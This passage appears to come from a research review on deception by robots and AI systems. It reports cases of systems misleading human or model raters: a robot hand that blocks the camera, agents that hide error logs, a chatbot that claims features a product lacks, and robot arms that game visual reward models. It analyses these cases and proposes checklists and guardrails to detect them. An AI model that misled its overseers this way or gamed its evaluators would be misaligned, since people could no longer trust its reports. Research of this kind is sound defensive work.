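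The comparison also favours the opaque robot by design, because its policy maximised the team's score, while the transparent robot gave up some of the score to communicate. The studies show that too much communication can hurt a short task, but not that people do better knowing less. They also leave out how someone who works with the same arm every day would benefit from knowing what it can do.

### A test that a reviewer can run

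Wagner and Arkin's conflict condition would pass any robot that shares its partner's payoff. The definitions of opacity suggest a more direct check, which needs only a simulator and a model of how the person learns:

1. List the robot's possible types, including any differences in goal or ability that would change what a person should do.
2. Run every type from the same starting point with the same simulated person, and record the person's belief at each step.
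3. Compare the beliefs across types. If they match for a person who acts optimally, the start is rationally opaque. If they also match whatever the person does, it is fully opaque.
4. Compare each belief with the truth and with the person's initial odds.
5. Tell the simulated person the robot's type at the outset, run everything again, and compare both sides' payoffs.
6. Repeat with people who learn quickly, slowly and forgetfully.

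Step 2 records the whole run because checking only final beliefs can miss a deception. An arm that exaggerates its motion towards the wrong bottle still ends up holding the right one, so everyone finishes with a correct belief and the arm looks transparent. The harm happens earlier, when the person has to act. With a car, for example, the pedestrian's belief matters when they step off the kerb.

Step 4 distinguishes withholding from misleading. In the block example, the robot is capable, but the simulated person's estimate of the probability that it is capable falls from 20% to 0% because the learning rule treats every leftward move as a sign of confusion. Someone who knew the robot's policy would see that both types move left, and would stay at 20%. In both cases the final belief is the same for either type of robot, but the simulated person has learned something false.

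Step 5 shows who benefits. These are the payoffs for the two worked examples, averaged over types for the blocks:

| | Person informed of the type | Person left to infer it |
|---|---|---|
| Plates, trusting person | Person 4, robot 2.4 | Person 2, robot 2.8 |
| Blocks, slow learner | Both 1.2 | Both 1 |

The plate robot gains from the person's false belief, so it has an incentive to deceive, and its designer should change the payoff or limit what the robot may do. The person's ignorance hurts both the block robot and the person. The block robot isn't deceiving anyone in the sense of acting *because* a false belief benefits it, and the remedy is an easier way to communicate. The person could still be harmed later by relying on what they wrongly learned about the block robot's abilities.

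When policies are noisy, beliefs will rarely match exactly, so the reviewer has to decide how small a gap to ignore. The results also depend on the model of the person, so a trial with real people is worth running. It should ask participants what they think the robot's abilities and goals are, then score their answers, as the tower study did. The same runs can show whether a robot hides evidence from a human evaluator if the evaluator's belief is used in place of the co-worker's.

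### Is it ever right to mislead someone for their own good?

A robot that passes the payoff comparison may still deceive a person if its designers built it to do so for that person's benefit. Shim and Arkin (2016), in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, argue that only this kind of deception is acceptable. Their examples from human life include placebos and a fake bus stop outside a German nursing home, where residents with Alzheimer's disease who want to go home can wait safely. They also cite a rehabilitation system that displayed less force than patients were exerting, to make the patients push harder.

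Shim and Arkin tested the idea on 34 people with an average age of 69. The participants sorted pills into weekly organisers while answering ten memory questions, and a small humanoid robot or a screen reacted to each answer. Half the participants received honest feedback. For the other half, the robot or screen treated further wrong answers as correct once a participant had made more than two mistakes.

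People who received the false praise reported less frustration, time pressure and effort. They averaged 5.3 correct answers, compared with 6.6 for the honest group, a difference that could easily be chance. Shim and Arkin read the lower effort as a sign of greater engagement. It could equally mean that people who thought they were doing well stopped trying so hard, which would be a poor result in rehabilitation.

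The evidence on frustration is also weak, because Shim and Arkin compared six ratings without adjusting for the number of comparisons. With a standard adjustment, only the difference in effort would remain significant.

The participants were undecided. They averaged 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5 when asked whether a robot may hide or misrepresent information if that helps people, and exactly 3 on the statement that a robot should always be honest. They were slightly more accepting of deception when the question named a particular setting. The debate continued in 2026, when the RO-MAN workshop *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* called for deceptive behaviour that still respects the autonomy of older people, patients and children.

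Transparency is useful even if some deceptions are harmless. Knowing what a robot can do helps people plan, notice faults and refuse unwanted help. In Sagheb and colleagues' simulations, transparent behaviour became optimal more often as the work went on longer. Someone who later discovers a well-meant deception may also discount the robot's honest signals, including its warnings.

### How people react when they find out

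People who see a robot's deception don't always recognise it. Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab the bottle a robot arm was about to take. After two honest practice rounds, the arm feinted. Seven people thought it had tried to deceive them. Of the other five, three assumed the arm had to move that way, and two thought a programmer had scripted the movement. Across the whole group, ratings of the robot as an adversary rose and trust fell. One player's trust stayed the same because the robot had broken no rules. Others accepted that it had played fairly but trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them.

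A larger study found the same mixed reactions when the deception was obvious and meant as fun. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that imitates street vendors who keep snatching an ice cream cone away before handing it over. They analysed ratings from 90 people who each experienced one straight handover and one teasing one. People found the teasing more enjoyable and engaging, and rated the robot that teased them as slightly more competent. But they also felt less safe and rated it as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent.

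Kim and colleagues found no significant differences between a short tease and one four times as long. People who managed to get the cone felt no safer than those who didn't. A drop in perceived safety may be acceptable for a vendor's robot if the teasing amuses people, but not for a robot that hands tools to a surgeon. Each person met each behaviour only once, so the ratings can't show whether trust would recover with familiarity or keep falling.

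People react more strongly when they lose something. In *Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025), 48 people bet chocolate coins on finding a card. One lamp-like robot played the dealer and another gave advice. For half the participants, the adviser was right nine times and then wrong in a final double-or-nothing round, after which the two robots celebrated together. For the other half, it was right all ten times.

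In the first group, 18 of the 24 people brought up the robots' intentions when interviewed, and 16 of them described deliberate deception. One said the adviser "back-stabbed" them. Only two thought it had made a mistake. This group also expressed more negative attitudes to robots in general than the other group, but Heimann Saadon and colleagues measured these attitudes straight after the game and caution that the effect may be temporary.

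The comparison can't isolate the effect of deception, because the people who felt betrayed had also lost all their coins, while the others had won. A third condition, with an honest mistake and no celebration, would have helped. Still, the study shows how readily people infer a plot, even from two desk lamps that can't speak. Designers can't count on people treating a misleading signal as a fault, and people may blame a robot for deception when there was none.

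The kind of deception may also matter. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* distinguishes among lies about the outside world (telling a widow that her husband is still alive), hidden abilities (a housekeeping robot that secretly records people), and faked abilities (a robot that acts as if it were in pain). A capable arm that always takes the small blocks also hides an ability, but a much less troubling one. None of the participants in Sagheb and colleagues' studies learned that their partner had been withholding anything, so their indifference between the two robots doesn't show how they would have felt if they had known.

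Esposito, Rossi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *RoboLeaks* that a robot misleading someone for their benefit should also display cues like those that give human liars away. This is meant to make the deception easier to catch, so that the robot seems more transparent and loses less trust. They outline a test in a classroom game but haven't run it. Designers would have to make the cues look involuntary, which is also deceptive. The cues might also fail as warnings, since even trained classifiers often misread the human versions. A plain statement afterwards of what the robot did and why would be easier to understand, and a reviewer could check whether it was true.

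## Training robots on feedback from people who have been misled

A robot can learn to mislead people before it works beside them, because engineers train some robots on people's ratings of their behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which a simulated robot had to grasp objects. People watched pairs of video clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal. A program worked out which reward function best explained their choices, and the robot trained on that reward. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it.

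The robot had no model of the raters and was not trying to fool them. From a single camera, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it, so raters rewarded both, and hovering in front is probably easier to learn. Raters using this method also work quickly. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) puts 5,000 labels at about five hours, or less than four seconds each. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help raters judge depth.

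Anyone watching that simulation from the side would have seen the trick, but the same problem can arise whenever a robot learns from human ratings. A rating depends on what the rater believes happened, so a robot can earn as much reward by changing that belief as by doing the task.

### How ratings reward a false impression

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the general name for this kind of training, usually assumes that raters see everything. If two episodes have true returns (total rewards) of $G_1$ and $G_2$, the rater prefers the first with probability

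$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G_1 - G_2)}}$$

where β measures how reliably the rater picks the better one. With enough comparisons, a learner can recover every return up to a constant, and that is enough to find the best policy.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when raters see only part of each episode. They assume that raters compare the returns they expect, given what they saw:

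$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

*O*(*s*) is what the rater sees of episode *s*, and *B* is the probability that the rater then assigns to each episode *s′* that might have taken place. A learner that treats $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the true return trains the robot to produce episodes that look good to the rater.

An episode's *overestimation error* is the amount by which it looks better than it was, and its *underestimation error* is the amount by which it looks worse. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two faults, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

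- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the best policy and has a higher overestimation error.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower true return than the best policy and a lower underestimation error. It gives up real performance to make a good impression, like a student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan the next step.

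Their main theorem covers cases where the same events always look the same to the rater. If the best-looking policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not the best-looking, then the best-looking policy must show at least one of these faults. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The best-looking policy looks better than the truly best one but is actually worse, so its gap is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation error or less underestimation error.

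### Hidden errors and needless proof

Lang and colleagues' main example is a software agent whose raters see only a log. The agent gets a reward of 1 for installing a driver. It can then try to install a second program, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts another 1. In one of their settings, the second installation works half the time. When the second program doesn't appear in the log, raters think it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it.

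| Policy | True return | How it looks to raters |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Try, and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

If the agent logs a failure, its total score is −4. If it logs nothing, raters can't tell whether it stopped early (1) or failed and hid the error (−5), so they average the two and give it −2. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. A robot arm has the same incentive if it can turn to block the camera's view after dropping something.

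Raters can remove the incentive to hide failures by being more suspicious. If they consider a hidden failure worse than an open one by *r*, the robot stops benefiting from hiding once they think the probability that silence means a hidden failure is above 5/(5 + *r*). Here *r* is 1, so they would have to be 83% sure. If they minded concealment much more and *r* were 20, they would only have to be 20% sure.

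But suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the driver. Suppose also that raters are 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1, but raters value it at −4.4. Trying the installation and logging any error is worth −2.5, and raters value it correctly, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated raters and found that the agents stopped hiding errors at the level of suspicion that the theory predicts.

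### When ratings can reveal the true reward

A learner could do better if it knew what raters see and believe, because it could then look for a reward function that explains their choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices then determine the true return up to a constant and an *ambiguity*:

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$$

**Γ** turns rewards for single states into returns for whole episodes, and **B** turns those returns into the returns raters expect after seeing each log or clip. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the returns that some reward function could produce but that leave all the raters' expectations the same. Ratings determine the true return only if no such change exists.

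The software example fails this test. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. If raters consider the two cases equally likely, their choices reveal only the average reward. A reward of 10 for each case fits those choices as well as −90 for success without suppression and 110 for success with it. A learner that settles on the second pair will train the agent to suppress errors, even if it has a perfect model of its raters. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, but letting raters see which command the agent used would.

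In a second example, successful installations are silent by default and failures appear in the log. The ratings do determine the true return in this case, even though raters still can't tell a silent success from no attempt.

Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner in four settings with simulated raters. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them. The learner that modelled the raters' beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because the reward was still ambiguous.

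Real raters' beliefs are much harder to model because they differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every detail of an episode. Small errors in the model have little effect when there is no ambiguity. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that affect the reward. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach further.

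### When a helper with the same goal blocks the view

A robot may block someone's view for reasons other than getting a better rating. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that have exactly the same payoff as the person they help. Only the person knows that payoff, and each side may see things that the other can't. An assistant's action is *observation interference* if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward, but would have given the person strictly more information. Unlike the tower-building arm, which hid its own type, these assistants hide facts about the world.

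An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person sees if the person responds optimally. In one example, the assistant installs a program on a computer whose log is switched off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if the program works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without the log, the person should not run the experiment, and both sides get 0. If the assistant switches the log on first, the person can run the experiment only when the program works, and both sides average 0.5. The best assistant therefore switches on the log, even though it shows when the installation has failed. In a very similar situation, an agent trained on ratings learns to hide its failures.

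Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why even a perfectly aligned assistant might interfere:

| Reason | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows something that it can't say | It hides the incompatible versions in a list of software | A free, unlimited channel for telling the person |
| The assistant needs to learn what the person wants | It makes two similar computers look different, to see which kind the person picks | A person who uses their choices to signal what they want, or free channels in both directions |
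| The person makes more mistakes when given more detail | It shows a short summary instead of the full manual | A person who always picks the better option |

The first kind of interference can leave the person better informed. If they know the assistant's rule, they can tell from a shortened list which versions are compatible, which they couldn't tell from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference, if we take into account what the person can infer from the assistant's whole policy. Someone who knows the policy also keeps accurate probabilities, which is why Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". But users often won't know the rule, and may conclude that the missing versions don't exist.

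The third reason is weaker than it sounds. In the example, a person chooses between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The manual gives the exact values, while the summary only identifies the better setting. The simulated person makes more mistakes when the difference in value seems small. With the summary, they always treat the difference as 4, its average, and the setting they choose is worth 3.93 on average. With the manual, they almost always choose correctly when the difference is 7 but only 73% of the time when it is 1, so the average falls to 3.86. Withholding the exact values therefore raises the average by less than 2%, and only if people's errors follow this pattern.

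Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of a number the person saw and a second number the assistant might know. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, and so making the choice itself, even though it knew the second number for only two of the five. As the person became more reliable, hiding products destroyed more useful information. When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the average payoff.

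A robot that blocks a camera's view may therefore have a benign reason, but its designer can narrow down the cause. Two of the three benign reasons disappear if the robot and the person can tell each other what they know. Emmons and colleagues point out that people have to spend time on messages and may misunderstand them. Still, if a robot can easily explain itself and keeps blocking the camera, its training reward is the first thing to investigate.

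### Judging after the consequences

Better cameras don't help when the harm comes later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, a team that includes Haimin Hu of the Deception Game, change when people give their ratings. Someone who rates an interaction as soon as it ends has to predict how things will turn out, and the AI system has just influenced that prediction. Liang and colleagues contrast two values:

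$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H}\,[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\,[U(s)]$$

*U*(*s*) is how well the person can expect to do if the true situation is *s*. The first value averages *U*(*s*) over the person's belief $b^H$ after the interaction, and the system can make that belief too optimistic. The second averages *U*(*s*) over the predictions $P^W$ of a world model, which simulates what happens next.

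In their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, the user acts on the system's advice, the world model simulates the result, and the rater sees that result before judging. The world model predicts results without access to what the system told the user. Errors in its predictions can still reinforce bad behavior, but the system can't get a better rating by changing those predictions.

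Liang and colleagues tested this on chatbots, not robots. In the main test, a shopper needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which of three products had it. The shopper's utility was −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. A larger language model served as both the rater and the world model during training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero, and the chatbot claimed features that the products didn't have. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility both rose.

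Then 200 people shopped with the finished chatbots, half with each:

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at ratings from the end of the conversation would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

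Feedback given in hindsight can also miss bad advice. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a suitable product would not have lost their approval. Liang and colleagues also note that one simulated outcome may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

Hindsight would be easy to provide for the grasping robot, because raters could see whether the object came along after the robot lifted its hand and carried it across the room. It is harder to provide for a car that narrowly misses a pedestrian, because a near miss has no visible consequence. The designer could simulate the same pass many times with a slightly faster pedestrian, then show raters how often the car hits the pedestrian. In both cases raters need a clear view of the outcome, since a later clip from the same blocked camera would be no better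 than the first.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "hindsight" for a different technique. It trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When an attempt fails, another model watches the video and describes what the robot did accomplish, and that description replaces the original instruction. This helps the robot learn more from failed attempts but doesn't protect against misleading video. If a camera angle leads to a wrong description, the robot learns the wrong meaning for the words.

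### Tests on robots in 2025 and 2026

Recent robot experiments mostly replace human raters with *visual reward models*, which score a video of the robot against its instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. Success rose from 17% to 27% of attempts, but the share in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead also rose, from 14% to 25%. Training on the simulator's own record of whether the arm succeeded raised the success rate by 14 percentage points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

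The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of 120 trials, compared with 8% before that training and 10% for policies trained on the true outcome.

Two routine checks had missed the problem. The first showed that success rose during training. The second showed that Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

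Luo and colleagues explain the result with a rule for how training changes the frequency of each outcome. In simplified form, treating all attempts of one kind as if they scored the same, it is

$$p_{\text{new}}(c) \propto p_{\text{old}}(c)\, e^{k\, r_c}$$

Here $r_c$ is the average score for outcome *c*, and *k* is how strongly training favors high-scoring outcomes. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which leaves about 0.18 for the other failures. With *k* = 2, chosen for illustration, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%, both replacing low-scoring failures. A failure can therefore become more common even when it scores lower than success, as long as it scores above the average for all attempts. A smaller *k* only slows the increase.

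The rule held in all nine of their main comparisons, including seven where they made the prediction before training. They also found a repair for robots trained in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, redraws the images and scores them again. In a block-stacking task, Robometer training had raised wrong-block stacks from 20% to 69%. With the repair, wrong-block stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. The repair removes credit for moving the wrong object, but it wouldn't have removed credit for a hand hovering in front of the right one.

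In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared perceived success with true success on 40 tasks. The robots started with random movements and learned only from a model's scores. With GPT-5 or Gemini as the rater, most failures were *reward hacking*, meaning that the scores were high but true success was low. When robots trained with the paper's own rater, SOLE-R1, failed, the rater more often recognised the failure but gave scores too flat or noisy to learn from. Robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1, compared with seven with GPT-5.

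All the raters tended to miss brief events, misread objects that were partly out of view, and give credit for coming close to finishing a task. The last two mistakes resemble those of the people who rated the grasping robot in 2017. When Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 only on videos of experts, reward hacking increased substantially, which suggests that raters need to be trained on failures as well as successes.

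*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) tested reward models with the decisive camera view hidden, and nearly all of them became less accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, Robometer's score fell from 0.58 to 0.53 and RynnValue's from 0.57 to 0.45. When no camera showed the task, most of the models that compared pairs of images still reported progress, because none of the systems could report that the evidence was insufficient.

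Studies with human raters show how hard it is to tell when a rater has been misled. In *RoboArena* (2025), people compared real robots, and in 11% of comparisons their preference disagreed with their own estimates of how far each robot had succeeded. One rater preferred a robot that failed but put a cloth near one of the right objects. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animations of robots. In some kinds of comparison, most of them chose the animation with the lower true score, even though the score was on the screen, because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy. These raters had a reason for their choice and may not have believed anything false, so a gap between ratings and a task score doesn't prove deception.

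None of these experiments tests whether a vision-language-action model trained on people's ratings learns to mislead those people. In the closest experiment, Schroeder and colleagues used SOLE-R1's scores to steer a vision-language-action model towards a specific goal, and its success rate rose from 2% to a median of 12%. The 2017 grasping robot is still the clearest example of a robot learning to mislead human raters.

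### A checklist for the designer

1. List pairs of outcomes that differ in value but look the same on the raters' screen, such as a near miss and a wide pass. For each pair, add a camera, a sensor reading or a marking that separates them. If nothing can, ratings won't teach the robot the difference.

2. Let raters answer "can't tell", and decide what that answer earns. If it earns more than a visible failure, the robot gains by hiding failures. If it earns as little as a failure, hiding stops paying, but the robot may waste effort on proving its successes. Where possible, fetch another view of the same attempt and ask again.

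3. Ask raters to describe what happened as well as which clip they prefer. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), requiring written reasons made people's judgements of robot videos more accurate. The descriptions also let the designer distinguish a rater with unusual taste from one with a false belief.

4. Delay the rating until the consequences are visible, or simulate them. Record an immediate rating too, because a large drop between the two shows that the robot makes a better impression than it deserves.

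5. Before training, collect a few hundred attempts by the untrained robot, and have someone with every camera view label each as a success, a plausible-looking failure or an obvious failure. Then have ordinary raters score the same attempts from their usual view. Following Luo and colleagues' rule, expect training to increase plausible-looking failures if they score above the average of the attempts they could replace. Their version of this check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

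6. During training, keep auditing random attempts with full views, and count each kind of failure separately. Detecting a rise like the one in wrong drawers, from 14% to 25%, takes about 200 audited attempts before training and 200 after for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Keep the audit footage out of the reward, and don't use it to choose between versions of the robot, or the final version may be one that happens to fool the auditors too.

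7. Plot the ratings and the audited outcomes together. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the difference the reward–oracle gap, and also tracks how often failures start to earn reward. If ratings rise because raters increasingly overestimate the robot, training is producing deceptive inflation, and raters need a better view. If raters underestimate the robot less but it does less useful work, the likely problem is overjustification, and the designer should make success cheaper to demonstrate.

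## Applying these methods to manipulation by language models

Hu and colleagues ended their 2023 paper on the Deception Game by suggesting that it could also help detect and prevent manipulation by language models. Two of them soon described how a safety game might work in a conversation, and other researchers have since built some of the parts. These researchers have tested guardrails that protect a simulated car, a shopping budget and a set of files, but none that protect a person's beliefs.

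A conversation also reverses the roles from the crossing, where the car learns from a person who might deceive it. Here the person learns from what a language model writes, and the model might deceive them. The belief that needs protecting is now the person's, and no filter can read it directly.

### A safety game for conversations

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. A seemingly harmless instruction to put the food in a bowl and microwave it could lead the child to use a metal bowl. A chatbot that plans for the child's possible next actions would specify a microwave-safe bowl.

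Their game has a state with three parts:

$$z = [\,s,\; z^{AI},\; z^{H}\,]$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, including the bowl, and $z^{H}$ is the person's beliefs and intentions. The system's internal state, $z^{AI}$, might be a language model's numerical representation of the conversation so far. The system has direct access only to $z^{AI}$ and must use it to estimate *s* and $z^{H}$. The person acts by writing messages, rating answers or doing something outside the conversation, such as buying a product.

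Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish a person's values from their needs. Values go into the objective that the system tries to maximise, so it can trade one against another. Needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, become hard constraints that no amount of helpfulness can outweigh. A system could learn these needs from designers' rules, from common sense absorbed in training, from explicit feedback (about an allergy, say) or by inferring them from someone's behaviour. To illustrate common sense, they show GPT-4 recognising the danger in a picture of a metal bowl in a microwave, but this is an anecdote with no error rate.

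The rest of the method works like the Deception Game. It uses a similar equation, and an imaginary adversary chooses the person's worst action from those the system considers possible. For each proposed message, a monitor checks whether a fallback policy could still keep the person safe if the message were sent. If it couldn't, the safety filter replaces the message.

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that such a filter prevents failure whatever the underlying model generates, as long as the monitor is accurate, the starting state is safe and the person's actions stay within the predicted range. This would be useful against manipulation because the designer wouldn't need to know the model's goal.

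The theorem covers only the *inferred* failure set, the internal states that the system classifies as possible violations of a need. If the system represents a misled person as well-informed, the theorem can hold while the person acts on a false belief. The proposed filter also uses the underlying model's internal state, so an error there would affect the filter too. Bajcsy and Fisac expect systems like this to have only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

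### A guardrail that recovers instead of refusing

Bajcsy and Fisac then helped to test part of the idea. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that most guardrails block outputs they classify as unsafe, which can be dangerous when something has already gone wrong. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to answer causes the crash.

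Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that reads a text description of the situation and estimates how safe each possible output is. It learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using a discounted safety rule like the one in ISAACS. The training signal is the real outcome, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. When ReGuard has to write a replacement, it chooses each token *a* (a word or part of one) with probability

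$$P(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_b(a) + \beta\, Q_s(a)}{T}\right)$$

$Q_b$ is the ordinary language model's score for the token, which keeps the text readable, and $Q_s$ is the learned safety score. The weight β sets how much safety counts, and *T* sets how random the choice is. ReGuard works without access to the internals of the model it guards, so the same guardrail can protect several models.

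In the main test, the guardrails steered a simulated car around obstacles by choosing left, right or straight on:

| Guardrail in control | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that knows the exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model trained on an AI judge's opinions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

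The comparison with the AI judge is the most informative, because it suggests that training on consequences works much better than training on another model's assessment of each action. The untrained models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might do better. ReGuard's monitor also had a serious weakness, as it detected only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback would have failed to recover.

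Pandya and colleagues then let the guardrails override other language models only when they detected danger. ReGuard again had the highest success rate. A version of LlamaGuard, an output classifier, had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger. Cars with LlamaGuard reached the goal no more often than cars without a guardrail. Adding a fallback policy helped little, because LlamaGuard looked only one step ahead and often flagged danger too late.

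In a shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart's total below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts. GPT-4o did equally well without special training, and three smaller models succeeded with four or five, but eight carts are too few to rank the models.

In the test closest to a conversation, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by another language model. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so it only had to persuade the driver. When it gave advice only at dangerous moments, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that listened only to urgent advice, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard adapted to that driver by stressing the danger and putting the recommended action in capitals.

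That is reasonable if the obstacle is real. But the training penalised only collisions and leaving the road, so an exaggerated warning that worked would have scored as well as an honest one. There is no sign that ReGuard invented dangers, but a guardrail trained this way could learn to mislead people for their own safety. Bajcsy and Fisac had already warned that a system that can predict people's responses could also manipulate them. They argue that a safety filter is harder to misuse because it considers all plausible responses without estimating which are likely. ReGuard lacks that protection because it learns from how one simulated driver usually responds.

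ReGuard therefore lacks both an adversary who chooses the worst response and an explicit model of someone's belief, which are central parts of the Deception Game. Pandya and colleagues also note that ReGuard needs a simulator with reliable outcomes and a definition of failure that stays fixed after training.

### Which parts have a counterpart in conversation

| At the crossing | In a conversation | Is there a usable counterpart? |
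|---|---|---|
| Physical state: positions and speeds | The text so far, and facts such as an account balance | Yes, for text and for records that software can read |
| Failure set: collisions and leaving the road | Overspending, injury or a harmful false belief | Yes for a budget; only partly for false beliefs |
| Types: pedestrian or rider | What a person wants, knows and notices, and how readily they trust | No complete list |
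| Admissible actions: a range of velocities for each type | Anything the person might write, conclude or do | Only where software limits the choices |
| Belief update: a known rule inside the car | How each message changes the person's mind | Only rough predictions |
| Fallback policy: brake or steer away | Correct a claim, show neutral information or bring in a human | Tested for driving and shopping, but not for false beliefs |

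The lack of limits on people's actions is a serious problem. At the crossing, the model can rule out a pedestrian moving at 8 metres per second, but no comparable limit applies to how someone might respond to a sentence. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest having a language model simulate many possible responses, but a filter that relied on these samples would not account for a response missing from them. Guarding against every conceivable response would be no better, because almost any advice could harm someone who misreads it. A fully robust chatbot would rarely have anything safe to say, much as the robust car rarely found a gap.

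A list of types made in one place may not work in another. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The effects of attempted manipulation differed between countries and between conversations about public policy, finance and health.

### Measuring a false belief

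A safety filter needs a number that becomes negative when someone has been badly misled. The nearest existing measure comes from Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. They write down the relevant facts and compare a listener's beliefs with them before and after a conversation:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\Big( \lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1 \Big)$$

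φ lists the facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The listener's probabilities are $b_0$ at the start and $b_n$ after *n* messages from the speaker. The double bars add up the errors over all the facts. A positive result, which Abdulhai and colleagues call *belief misalignment*, means that the listener has ended up further from the truth.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested the belief misalignment measure on simulated conversations in which, for example, a seller tried to get a buyer to view a house. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated at 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures. The researchers then trained a small model with a penalty for belief misalignment. Its belief misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version. Its average task reward was also lower,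 at 0.40 instead of 0.53, although rewards varied widely between conversations.

Adding up the errors can hide a serious deception. Suppose a buyer is 50% sure of each of five facts about a house, an initial error of 2.5. After six messages, the buyer is 90% sure of the truth about four of them, but also 90% sure that the house has a garage, which it doesn't. The total error has fallen to 1.3, so *R* is −0.2 and the conversation counts as informative. A safety filter could instead limit the error on each fact:

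$$g(b) = \tau - \max_i |\phi_i - b_i|$$

With τ = 0.8, the garage makes the margin −0.1, which is a failure. A stricter τ at purchase would also fail a seller who had left the buyer needlessly uncertain. This margin function is only a suggestion, and it works only for facts that somebody has listed and checked.

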